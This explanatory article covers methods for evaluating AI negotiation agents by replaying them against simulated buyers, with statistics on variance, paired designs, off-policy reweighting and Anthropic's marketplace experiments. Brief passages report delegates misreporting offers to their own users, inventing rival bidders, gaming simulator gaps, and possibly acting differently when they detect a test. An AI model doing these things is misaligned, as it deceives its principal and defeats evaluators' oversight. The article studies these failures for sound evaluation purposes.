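# Evaluating an AI negotiator by replaying its policy against simulated counterparts

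## What does it mean to judge a negotiator's policy instead of its deal?

An AI negotiator is a software agent that bargains over a price or a contract for a person or a firm. Today it is usually a large language model with instructions and some tools. One way to evaluate such an agent is to look at a deal it has struck. Another is to evaluate its policy, the rule by which it bargains, by running the agent many times against simulated opponents and averaging what it wins.

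Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to sell her old camera. She is the *principal*, the person or organisation the AI negotiates for, and the agent is her *delegate*. The other party, the *counterpart*, is a human buyer here, but in other sales it could be a second AI agent or a simulation. The woman would rather keep the camera than sell it for less than $60. The buyer would pay up to $100, though neither she nor the delegate knows this. Each of these limits is a *reservation value*, the worst price a party would accept before walking away, and the $40 range between them is the *bargaining zone*. If the buyer's limit were $50, the zone would be empty and the delegate ought to leave without a deal. The two sides settle on $70, which completes one *episode*, a negotiation from its first move to a deal or a walk-away. The principal has gained $10 above her limit out of the $40 available, so her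 *surplus share* is 0.25. An episode without a deal counts as 0.

It is hard to say whether $70 is a good result, partly because the answer depends on the buyer's limit, which the seller never learns. If that limit had been $72, a price of $70 would have given her a share of 0.83, close to the best anyone could have done. A real buyer has every reason to keep the limit quiet, but in a simulation the evaluator sets it, which is a large part of simulation's appeal. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a price-bargaining test that hides the simulated counterpart's limit, urgency and temperament from the delegate but shows them to the evaluator.

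Even when the limit is known, the result of a single negotiation depends partly on which buyer the delegate happens to meet. Suppose two delegates have each sold the camera for $70. The first asks for a little over $70 and takes the first decent offer, while the second opens at $98 and lowers its price slowly. Each then meets the same four buyers, all with a limit of $100. The first delegate gets $70 every time, for an average share of 0.25. The second gets $90 from two buyers and $70 from a third who haggles hard, and the fourth walks away, so its average share is about 0.44. A principal who saw only the third negotiation would judge the delegates equal, and one who saw only the fourth would prefer the first delegate. The second delegate's advantage also depends on the mix of buyers. If one of the two buyers who paid $90 had walked away instead, the averages would have been equal.

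The *policy* stays constant across these sales. It is the rule by which the delegate turns what it knows and has heard into its next move. Zhang and colleagues define it formally as a function from the delegate's information at a given round (the offers and messages so far, its own private facts such as the reservation value, and its beliefs about the other side) to an action, which is an offer at some price, an acceptance or a rejection, together with a message. Judging the policy means asking what this function would bring the principal over the whole range of buyers she might meet, which in practice means estimating an average.

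The same delegate can also get a different result from the same buyer. Language models draw each word from a probability distribution, so a second attempt may open at another price or concede a message sooner. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used car, with a seller who could get $18,000 elsewhere and a buyer who could pay a dealer $22,000. Identical instructions still produced different outcomes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) measured such variation by running five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 18 and 46 per cent of the tasks did not get the same grade of pass, partial or fail in every run. These tasks were not negotiations, so the figure does not carry over directly, though a talkative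 counterpart seems more likely to add variation than to remove it.

Averages are much steadier. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a benchmark of buying and selling agents, repeated all 160 of its tasks with three random seeds and found that overall scores varied little, far less than the gap between proprietary and open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues tested models against six families of simulated counterpart and found that each kept a recognisable style of bargaining, with much larger differences between models than within one. A model's bargaining style therefore appears stable enough to measure. Counting closed deals would not reveal it. Among Zhang and colleagues' agents, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 per cent of possible deals and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 per cent, but the first won a surplus share of 0.522 and the second 0.694.

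A firm that delegates many deals collects something close to its delegate's average result. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, starts from such a firm, which is deciding whether to delegate a whole class of procurement contracts. The seller has only one camera and will never meet most of the buyers behind that average, but she too has to choose her delegate before there is a deal to look at, so she can only compare what each one tends to bring. She need not prefer the higher average. If she needs the money by Friday, a delegate that reliably gets $70 may suit her better than one that gets $90 half the time and sometimes comes back with nothing. Reliability is also a property of the policy, and small failure rates add up over many deals. A delegate that closes nine out of ten feasible deals has only about a 35 per cent chance of closing ten in a row, if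 the episodes are independent.

### The policy is the whole deployed system

An AI negotiator's policy depends on more than the underlying model, so reporting a score for "Claude" or "GPT" alone leaves out part of what was tested. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, suggest viewing a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A deployed negotiator also has tools, perhaps a price database, and often a memory of earlier conversations. A change to any of these makes an earlier score doubtful.

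Newer model versions did not always negotiate better in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won a larger share of the surplus than GPT-5.4 (0.606 against 0.531), but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 won a smaller share than the older Opus 4.6 (0.660 against 0.694), and the confidence intervals for the two Opus models do not overlap. A principal who upgraded from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, assuming the newer model was better, would have lost a little on the average sale.

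The evidence on prompts is less consistent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which entrants designed and refined prompts for negotiation agents, a format that assumes wording matters. Imas and his co-authors found that outcomes depended heavily on who had written the instructions, while better models made little difference. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which describes an office marketplace run by AI agents, reported nearly the opposite. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for asking prices, but the same broken bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $38 when a weaker model did the selling and $65 when a stronger one did. The set-ups may explain some of this difference. In the car experiment, people wrote a strategic playbook and earned a bonus that rose with the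 surplus, whereas the marketplace agents worked from interviews of under ten minutes. Nobody can say in advance which component will matter most, which is a good reason to score the complete system.

A negotiator's score also depends on how involved its principal is. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared delegates that had only a written description of the user's preferences with delegates that could consult a user (played by another language model) and needed that user's consent to the final deal. Over 11,200 runs, seven games and eight models, delegates with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gain disappeared when the user replied only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user took part in the opening consultation and then became passive. The effect also varied by model.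 In a negotiation over a service contract, having a user raised Claude Haiku 4.5's payout by 37.9 per cent and cut Claude Sonnet 5's by 22.9 per cent, so no standard correction can convert a score from one arrangement to the other.

Some changes are harmless. *From Chats to Markets* varied the temperature between 0 and 1 for two models on 32 of its tasks and found no systematic effect on the overall score, but only rerunning the tests could show that.

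### Why an AI delegate can be run again

To *replay* a negotiation is to put the same delegate back in the same situation with a counterpart that can respond afresh. A recording of the original conversation isn't enough. Suppose the original delegate asked for $85 and the buyer answered "$70, final". If the delegate asks for $95 in the rerun, the recorded answer doesn't show how the buyer would respond, because the buyer never heard that price. The evaluator restores the starting state (the item, the limits, the instructions and whatever the delegate's memory held before the first message), starts an empty conversation, lets the two sides bargain to an end, records the result and repeats the process.

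No one can replay a negotiation this way with a human agent. An estate agent who sold the same house to the same buyer twice would remember from the first sale how far the buyer was willing to go. Psychologists and economists instead test many people once each, which tells them much more about people in general than about any single negotiator. In the car experiment's human comparison, each participant took one role and bargained with one partner, while the researchers could pair the AI agents with many counterparts and see which differences stayed with an agent across counterparts.

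Evaluators can judge an AI negotiator's policy because they can copy the AI. Kovarik and colleagues point out that one can run multiple copies of an AI, erase its memory and observe it in simulated environments. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a 2025 survey by the economists Hadfield and Koh, adds that such experiments are cheap, can be run at scale, and can have stakes that mirror those of the real setting. The copy must be faithful, however, and a principal who rents a model over the internet can copy her prompt and settings but has to trust the provider to keep the model itself unchanged. Kovarik and colleagues also assume that a well-built simulation looks the same to the agent as reality, though they concede that this assumption can be problematic. Hadfield and Koh, judging the models of 2025, were more confident and wrote that for the foreseeable future AI agents could not tell the laboratory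 from the real world. If a later AI negotiator can spot a test and bargains differently when it does, the simulations won't show how it bargains in real negotiations, however many copies the evaluator runs.

### What a replay score leaves unsettled

If the seller asks why her camera sold for only $70, replay can show that her delegate usually does better with such buyers, but not whether the delegate misread the buyer's fourth message or invented a rival bidder. Somebody has to read the transcript to find that out. Pan and colleagues had a language model search their transcripts for misconduct, such as telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. They found misconduct towards the delegate's own user in 14.3 per cent of games with a user present. It was uncorrelated with payout, so a principal could not have detected it from the payouts.

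Sediqin and colleagues applied four checks to every recorded pass: whether the benchmark's own grader reproduces the result, whether the agent did the work, whether its closing report was true, and whether the result holds up over repeated runs. Only the last check needs more than the saved record of a single run. Of the 84 recorded passes, 19 cleared all four.

Even when the transcripts are clean, the replay score depends on simulated buyers, which may not be realistic. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), language models bargained actively in a simulation but never closed a deal, although simple hand-written policies could reach agreement in the same environment by conceding as time ran out. Even the most skilful delegate would score 0 against a buyer that never agrees.

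The other doubt is whether the score rewards behaviour that works only on the simulation. In the simulator that Zhang and colleagues built, the counterpart walks away only when the current offer is beyond its reservation value. A delegate that keeps demanding $95 from a buyer with a limit of $100 may run out of rounds, but it will never drive that buyer off, as it might a person. Plain stubbornness did poorly in their tests (a hand-coded baseline that barely conceded won a share of only 0.273), but a system tuned against the simulator could find a cleverer way to exploit this gap between simulated and real buyers. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect buyers of AI agents to worry about benchmark gaming, and think them right to, but the problem can arise without any intent to cheat. Participants in the car experiment could test their instructions in simulation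 as often as they liked before submitting them. Someone who keeps rewriting a prompt until the simulated price goes up can't tell from that price whether she has learned something about buyers or only about the simulator.

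## How does replay estimate a policy's expected outcome?

The simulated price that goes up as someone rewrites a prompt is an average over a number of runs. It serves as an estimate of something nobody can observe directly, namely what the delegate would bring its principal on average over all the negotiations it might face. This is the policy's *expected utility*, where utility means the worth of an outcome to the principal, either in dollars beyond her limit or as a surplus share. With π for the policy, it is

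V(π) = E[ U(s, c, ε) ]

Here s is the situation (the item, the principal's limit, who speaks first, and the number of rounds), c is the type of counterpart (its limit, urgency and temperament), and ε is the randomness in what the two sides then do. U is the utility at the end of the episode, and E is the average over s, c and ε, weighted by how often each case occurs. The evaluator chooses how often each situation and type occurs, and this choice can change which policy scores highest.

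Zhang and colleagues point out that expected utility equals the probability of a deal multiplied by the average utility of the deals struck, because failing to reach a deal has a utility of 0. In the camera example, the second delegate sold to three of four buyers at an average share of 0.58, so its expected utility is 0.75 × 0.58 ≈ 0.44.

No one can list every conversation two parties might have, so the evaluator takes a sample:

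1. Draw a situation and a counterpart type.
2. Run one episode from a clean start.
3. Score the outcome for the principal.
4. Repeat this n times and average the scores.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the scores by √n, and report the result beside the average.

The number from the last step is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the average and the true V(π) due to random sampling. If surplus shares have a standard deviation of 0.30, then 400 episodes give a standard error of 0.30/20 = 0.015, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs about 0.03 either side of the average. Halving the interval takes 1,600 episodes. A standard deviation of 0.30 is a reasonable guess for price bargaining. Zhang and colleagues report intervals of about ±0.015 on 1,200 feasible episodes per model, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.25. The standard error covers only sampling error,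 however. If the simulated buyers concede too easily, more episodes will only give a more precise estimate of what the delegate wins from those buyers.

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, running 500 negotiations for each of seven methods. Six parties bargained over a new sports facility, and the main measure was how often all six agreed. The best method, which inferred the other parties' preferences from both their offers and their words, reached full agreement 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a version that used only offers and 37 per cent for plain prompting. Each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 3 points. The 25-point lead over plain prompting is many times larger than that, but the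 6-point lead over the offers-only version is a little under two standard errors, which leaves some doubt about whether using the parties' words helped.

### Why the same settings give different results

Scores differ between episodes partly because the situations differ and partly because the same situation can turn out differently on a second run. Evaluators often try to remove the second source of variation by setting the model's temperature to 0, which makes it always choose the most probable word, but in practice the results still vary. Rounding, and the way a server batches and parallelises requests, can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two software set-ups at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 attempts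 in all. The same agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst run, and temperature 0 did not reliably narrow the spread.

A small difference early in a run can decide the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens (words or word fragments). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Nobody has shown this for haggling at this scale, but a delegate that opens at $90 in one run and $95 in the next gives the buyer a different offer to answer, and the two conversations can diverge from there.

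*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, had two configurations that differed only in a simulated user who stepped in after a first attempt had failed, so the first attempts should have been identical. Yet at temperature 0, the first attempt passed in one configuration and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent). By contrast, *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, covers three runs of each model on every benchmark, and almost 90 per cent of the scores varied by less than a point. The largest variation was on a test of only 100 questions.

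The two findings are compatible. If 113 tasks flip independently and are as likely to go one way as the other, the overall pass rate typically moves by about √113/980, or 1.1 points, because most of the flips cancel out.

Another drawback of temperature 0 is that the delegate may not run at that setting in actual use. One model in the programming tests solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4 per cent at 0. *From Chats to Markets* found no such effect in buying and selling, but testing the delegate at the settings the principal will use is safer, even though the results will vary more.

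With a fixed budget, it is usually better to draw new situations than to rerun old ones. Let B be the variance between situations in the delegate's average score, and W the variance between reruns of the same situation. With S situations run R times each, the standard error is

√( B/S + W/(S·R) )

Suppose the variance between situations, B, is 0.063 and the variance within a situation, W, is 0.027. The total variance is then 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.30. Running 400 situations once each gives a standard error of 0.015. Running 40 situations ten times each takes the same number of runs but gives a standard error of 0.041, because the average then depends heavily on which 40 situations came up. In the programming tests, the tasks clearly differed a great deal in difficulty. One agent solved a task on a single attempt 34.4 per cent of the time. If every task had been equally hard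 for it, it would have solved a task five times in a row 0.5 per cent of the time, but it did so on 15.5 per cent of tasks.

Some reruns are still worthwhile, because without them the evaluator can't separate W from B and so can't tell the principal how much her own sale depends on chance.

### Comparing two policies on the same negotiations

Usually the evaluator wants to know which of two policies is better. Suppose each policy gets 400 episodes, with situations drawn separately, and surplus shares have a standard deviation of 0.30. Each policy's average then has a standard error of 0.015, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(0.015² + 0.015²), or about 0.021. A true gap of 0.04 is about 1.9 standard errors, just below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. If the evaluator repeated the comparison many times, the observed gap would exceed that threshold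 only about 47 per cent of the time.

Now suppose both policies face the same 400 situations. Some of these are hard for any delegate, perhaps because the buyer is stubborn, and some are easy, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together. The evaluator subtracts one score from the other within each situation and averages the differences, which cancels much of the variation the policies share. The standard error of the average difference is

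√( (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n )

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between the scores. With ρ = 0.7 this comes to √(0.054/400), or about 0.012. The same gap of 0.04 is now 3.4 standard errors wide, and the evaluator would detect it in about 93 per cent of attempts. To detect it four times in five, the unpaired design needs roughly 880 episodes per policy and the paired one about 265.

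The correlation of 0.7 follows from the variances above if each situation helps or hurts both policies equally and the reruns are independent, since the correlation is then B/(B + W) = 0.063/0.09 = 0.7. Real delegates with very different styles may have less correlated outcomes. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the correlation separately, because the standard deviation of the 400 differences already reflects it.

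Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, worked out this arithmetic for simulations that draw their chance events from a *seed*, a number that fixes a computer's sequence of random draws. When the two standard deviations are equal, r paired runs give about the same precision as r/(1 − ρ) independent ones, so the 800 paired episodes in the example are equivalent to nearly 2,700 independent ones. Sharma tested pairing on a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing tax policies with and without a basic income on 22 shared seeds. The estimated fall in wealth inequality was 0.039 on the Gini scale with or without pairing. The paired interval ran from a fall of 0.027 to a fall of 0.052, while the unpaired interval ran from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018 and so couldn't rule out a rise in inequality. The correlations in that simulator were mostly above 0.9, which is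 probably higher than they would be in a negotiation test. Sharma also notes that pairing makes the estimate less precise when the correlation is negative, as it might be if one delegate did well exactly where the other did badly.

Two simulations with the same seed lose their alignment as soon as one uses a random number that the other doesn't. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) found this problem in disease models, in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, and it also affects scripted buyers. Suppose a buyer draws a number to decide whether to walk away, but only when the offer is beyond its limit. If one delegate makes such an offer in the second round and the other doesn't, then from that point on the two buyers use the same random numbers for different decisions, and they behave differently for reasons unrelated to the delegates.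 Klein and colleagues solve this by giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers and resetting the streams at every time step, so that the draw for whether to accept in round four, for example, is the same whatever happened before. In some of their applications this cut the number of simulations needed by more than a factor of ten.

If a language model plays the buyer, the evaluator can fix the buyer's limit and instructions but can't remove all randomness from its replies, since even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. Pairing policies on the same situations then removes the variation between situations but not between reruns.

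Roles also need to be balanced. Suppose sellers in some test tend to win 0.6 of the bargaining zone, regardless of skill. If delegate A sells to delegate B and wins 0.6, A looks like the better negotiator. When the evaluator has B sell to A, B wins 0.6, and each averages 0.5 over both roles. Who opens matters too, because the first price tends to pull later ones towards it. Zhang and colleagues control for both effects by running equal numbers of episodes in each of the four combinations of buyer or seller and first or second mover, and they give every model the same seeded situations. Averaging over the combinations suits a general ranking, but the woman with the camera will only ever sell, so the seller's half of the test is the relevant one for her.

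The situations should also include some in which no deal is worthwhile. If every test buyer can pay more than the seller's limit, a delegate that closes at any price will never make a loss, and the test can't show whether it would sell a $60 camera for $48. Cases with no worthwhile deal have no zone to divide, so the surplus share doesn't apply. The evaluator either scores in dollars, counting that sale as −$12 and a walk-away as 0, or reports bad deals separately. A third of the episodes in Zhang and colleagues' test have an empty zone. Of the 13 models, only Qwen3.6-Plus struck a losing deal in these episodes, in 0.17 per cent of cases, or one in 600. GLM-5.1 offered prices beyond its own limit in some of them, but no one accepted. A count of losing deals would leave out these offers, though a buyer with a different limit might have accepted them.

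### Starting from a real negotiation

Transcripts of real negotiations are an obvious alternative to made-up situations. A firm that has used AI delegates for a year has thousands of transcripts of negotiations with real people, and would like to know how a new delegate would have done in the same negotiations. But as with the recorded "$70, final", the old replies stop applying once the new delegate says something different.

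One way around this is to make the new model repeat what the old one did in the recorded conversation. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output, copies the user's turns from the transcript and regenerates only the model's. A recorded tool result, such as the output of a database lookup, is valid only if the model makes the same request again. The method therefore makes up to eight attempts, keeps the first that matches, and uses the recorded turn if none does. This is sensible for tracing influence, but in an evaluation it would force the new delegate to make the old delegate's offers, so the evaluator couldn't see how the new delegate's own offers differ.

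Another method keeps the recorded replies and lets a language model choose when to send them. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, compared this kind of script with other simulated users on 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. When the new agent departed from the recorded session, none of the scripted messages fitted, and the simulated user mostly accepted what the agent had done or told it to carry on. This happened at least once in 96 per cent of the scripted replays. It would do more damage in haggling, because a buyer who passively accepts ends the negotiation at the delegate's last price.

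There are three better remedies, and each answers a slightly different question.

The evaluator uses the transcript to build a simulated version of the person, then restarts the conversation from the first message. Kim and colleagues extract what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped it. After each turn by the new agent, the simulator checks which conditions now hold and replies accordingly. For a camera buyer, the extracted record might include a wish for a spare battery and a complaint about scratches that the buyer raises only if the price stays above $80.

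To test whether its simulator was sensitive to a change of policy, the study replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. The second agent should have done better, and it won 66 per cent of comparisons with the study's simulator and 56 per cent with the scripted one, though the 56 per cent could easily be due to chance. The second agent still lost about a quarter of the tasks with the better simulator, which leaves some doubt about that simulator too.

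A simulated person built from a whole transcript can also reproduce the effects of the old delegate's faults when a new delegate is tested. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, call this look-ahead bias. In their example, a shop's agent can recommend one of two items. One leads to a purchase 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the old agent recommended them equally often, so half of its customers bought. The evaluator labels each logged customer "bought" or "left" and trains a simulator on those labels. A new agent that always recommends the better item would really sell to 80 per cent of customers, but the simulator still produces purchases half the time, because each customer's label already determines the outcome.

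The same thing would happen with a buyer described as "loses patience and leaves" when he left only because the old delegate ignored his questions. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing people only by what was true before the conversation began, or updating their state turn by turn from the conversation so far. This is hard in negotiations because a buyer who paid $70 has shown only that his limit was at least $70. The evaluator has to estimate the limit itself, and the old delegate's skill affects how much the transcript reveals.

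In **branching from a midpoint**, the evaluator keeps the real conversation up to some turn and lets the new delegate take over. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested a version of this on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time, but for one kind the prediction was 21 times too low. Their largest errors arose mainly because the test environment, including its tools, did not match the real one. Using conversations shaped by an older model mattered less, and if the environment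 had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

One reply can show whether a model has misled a user about a tool, but it rarely settles a price, so a branched negotiation needs a simulated counterpart from the branch onwards. The turns before the branch are real, so the simulator has some of the person's own words to imitate, which should help. But the old delegate produced its side of those turns. For example, a branch after the buyer's "$70, final" shows how the new delegate handles a firm buyer after an $85 opening, but the new delegate might have opened at $98 and never received that reply. The average over such branches is the value of following the old policy up to the branch and the new one after it. It equals V(π) only if the new delegate would have played the turns before the branch in the same way.

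Branching is better suited to examining single decisions. From the same moment, the evaluator can run one set of branches in which the delegate accepts $70 and another in which it asks for $78, and see which earns more. Branching is also good for finding failures. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a method that writes three alternative user replies at a chosen turn and compares them with the original to find the continuation likely to change the conversation most. Because this method deliberately selects unusual replies, the average result over them is not a sound estimate of the expected outcome.

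**Reweighting the logs.** The third remedy, *off-policy evaluation*, needs no simulator. It estimates what one policy would earn from records that another policy produced. The probability of a whole transcript is a product of the probabilities of the buyer's messages and those of the delegate's messages, each given the conversation so far. Only the delegate's part depends on which delegate is bargaining. If one divides the transcript's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, the buyer's part cancels, leaving

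w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is the delegate's message at turn t and hₜ is everything before it. The estimate is the average of w × U over the logged negotiations.

Suppose the old delegate opened at $85 in 80 per cent of sales, with an average share of 0.3, and at $95 in the other 20 per cent, with an average share of 0.5. The new delegate reverses the proportions and is otherwise identical. The $85 sales then get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the $95 sales a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.46, which is the average share the new delegate would get, and it is based entirely on real buyers' replies. The method works only if the old delegate sometimes did what the new one does. If it never opened at $98, reweighting its sales cannot show how buyers respond to $98.

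The variance of the weight can grow exponentially with the length of the negotiation, because a language model chooses its messages token by token and every token contributes a factor to the product. Suppose that at each token there are two options, which the old model picks equally often and the new one picks 60 and 40 per cent of the time. The factor is then 1.2 or 0.8, and its average under the old model is exactly 1. Its average square is 1.04, so after T tokens the variance of the weight is 1.04ᵀ − 1. A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged cases by the average squared weight to estimate how many equally weighted cases they are equivalent to. The results for 10,000 logged negotiations are below.

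| Tokens written by the delegate | Typical weight | Variance of the weight | 10,000 logs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | about 6,800 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 50 | about 200 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 330 million | less than one |

A delegate's side of a negotiation is commonly a few hundred tokens long. At that length, nearly every transcript has a weight close to zero, and the estimate depends on whether the log contains one of the very rare transcripts with an enormous weight. Usually it doesn't, and the estimate is far too low.

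In dialogue research, *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018) described the variance of such weights as very high and possibly infinite, and capped them, which steadies the estimate but adds some bias. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) studies training rather than evaluation, but its runs became severely unstable once the variance from the weights grew large. Restarting with a simulator doesn't automatically avoid the problem either. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that for a simulator with look-ahead bias, the variance of the correction it would need is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1 after T turns, where η is the least variance that any single turn adds. If η is 0.1, this bound is 1.6 after ten turns and 5.7 after twenty.

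A more elaborate estimator, the *doubly robust* one, uses a model to predict the score of each outcome under the new policy, then corrects the model's errors with weighted data from the logged cases. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows why this still fails for long texts. When nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction disappears, leaving only the uncorrected prediction. The paper also points out that people who use a model through a provider's interface often can't see the probabilities needed to compute the weights, which would rule out the method for most principals who rent their delegate.

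Their own solution replaces the probability ratios with weights that are larger when a logged response is closer in meaning to what the new model would write. It beat the older estimators in their tests, which used single responses. It is doubtful that it would work for bargaining, because "I can do $70" and "I can do $90" are nearly the same sentence, but the difference matters to the principal.

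Other researchers have narrowed the question or gone back to simulation. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reweights only two choices per turn, which tool to use and which style to adopt, and does not claim to give an unbiased value for whole conversations. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids explicit weights by learning a simulator of the environment from real logs and running the new agent in it from the start.

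When a new delegate bargains differently from the old one, starting fresh against simulated counterparts is the only one of the three methods that estimates the value of the whole policy. Reweighting is still useful when the change is small and the firm has planned for it. For example, a firm can have its delegate choose at random between opening at $85 and $95, and record the odds. It then needs only one probability ratio to reweight each negotiation, however long it lasts, and can estimate the effect of any other mix of those two openings from real buyers alone.

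## What counts as a good outcome when the principal's wishes are only partly known?

Restarting a negotiation, branching from its middle and reweighting old logs all average U, the worth of each outcome to the principal. So far U has been easy to write down because the camera seller wanted money. She may also need the camera gone by Friday, or not want to push a neighbor too hard on price, and she may not have told her delegate either of these things. An evaluator who scores only price could run ten thousand episodes, shrink the standard error almost to zero, and find the delegate that gets the best price, but that may not be the delegate she should use.

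Evaluators can check a scoring rule by asking people how much they like the results that score highly. Anthropic's Project Deal, the office marketplace mentioned earlier, allows this check.

### Better deals that people did not clearly prefer

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they would sell or might buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each person's answers became the standing instructions for their Claude agent. Everyone had a budget of $100, paid afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's chat system, and nobody could step in once trading began.

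The researchers ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people, interviews and belongings, in effect replaying a whole market. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people exchanged their goods according to its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which run was real only after filling in a survey.

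Opus completed more deals than Haiku and got better prices. In the two mixed runs, a person represented by Opus completed 2.07 more deals than they would have with Haiku. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. In a regression over all 782 deals, holding the item constant, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The mean price was $20.05 and the median was $12. An item was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, though this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

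Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own trading partners, so the price figures may overstate the model's effect if Opus simply found better opportunities. This matters much less to a principal than to someone studying haggling skill, because a principal benefits as much from a better buyer as from a better argument, and in a market like this one the search for a partner is part of the policy.

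The raw average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both were Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that the regression attributes to the buyer's model, so part of it probably comes from the two kinds of pair trading different items.

Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics in their interviews got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had named asking prices about $26 higher. Their items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), and buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics paid $0.56 more than other buyers. Both differences are well within chance. People chose these instructions themselves, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between models, which Anthropic assigned at random.

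The survey results were less clear than the prices. Participants ranked the four bundles of goods that their agents had bought and sold for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345). Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.217 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could also be due to chance. Fairness ratings were nearly identical, at 4.05 and 4.06, where 4 means fair to both sides.

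Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't seem to notice, but there are other possible explanations. A sample of 28 people is too small to reliably detect a preference of the size observed. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer the Opus bundle for the result to be significant. If 61 per cent of people truly prefer that bundle (the share observed), a test of this size would detect the preference only about one time in six, and detecting it four times in five would take roughly 170 people. People may also have cared more about which things they ended up with than about $3 on the price, in which case the price estimates could be accurate and still be a poor guide to which bundle someone would choose.

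A price score leaves out some of the participants' wishes. One told the interviewer that, since he'd be trading with colleagues, "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that followed this instruction could score worse on price than one that ignored it. Another person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A count of deals would include that purchase as a success, and a price comparison might also rate it well if the price was low.

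### How much a short interview tells the delegate

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how well agents predicted the preferences of the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Each participant also ranked ten books, and this ranking agreed with the agent's on 61 per cent of pairs.

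Anthropic calls that surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is. But ten books make 45 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. After the chat, the agent ordered only about five more pairs correctly than that, and it still got 17 or 18 wrong. If these mistakes were mostly between books the person liked about equally, they would matter little. If they were spread evenly, an agent that traded one book for another it ranked higher would leave its principal worse off about four times in ten, however well it negotiated.

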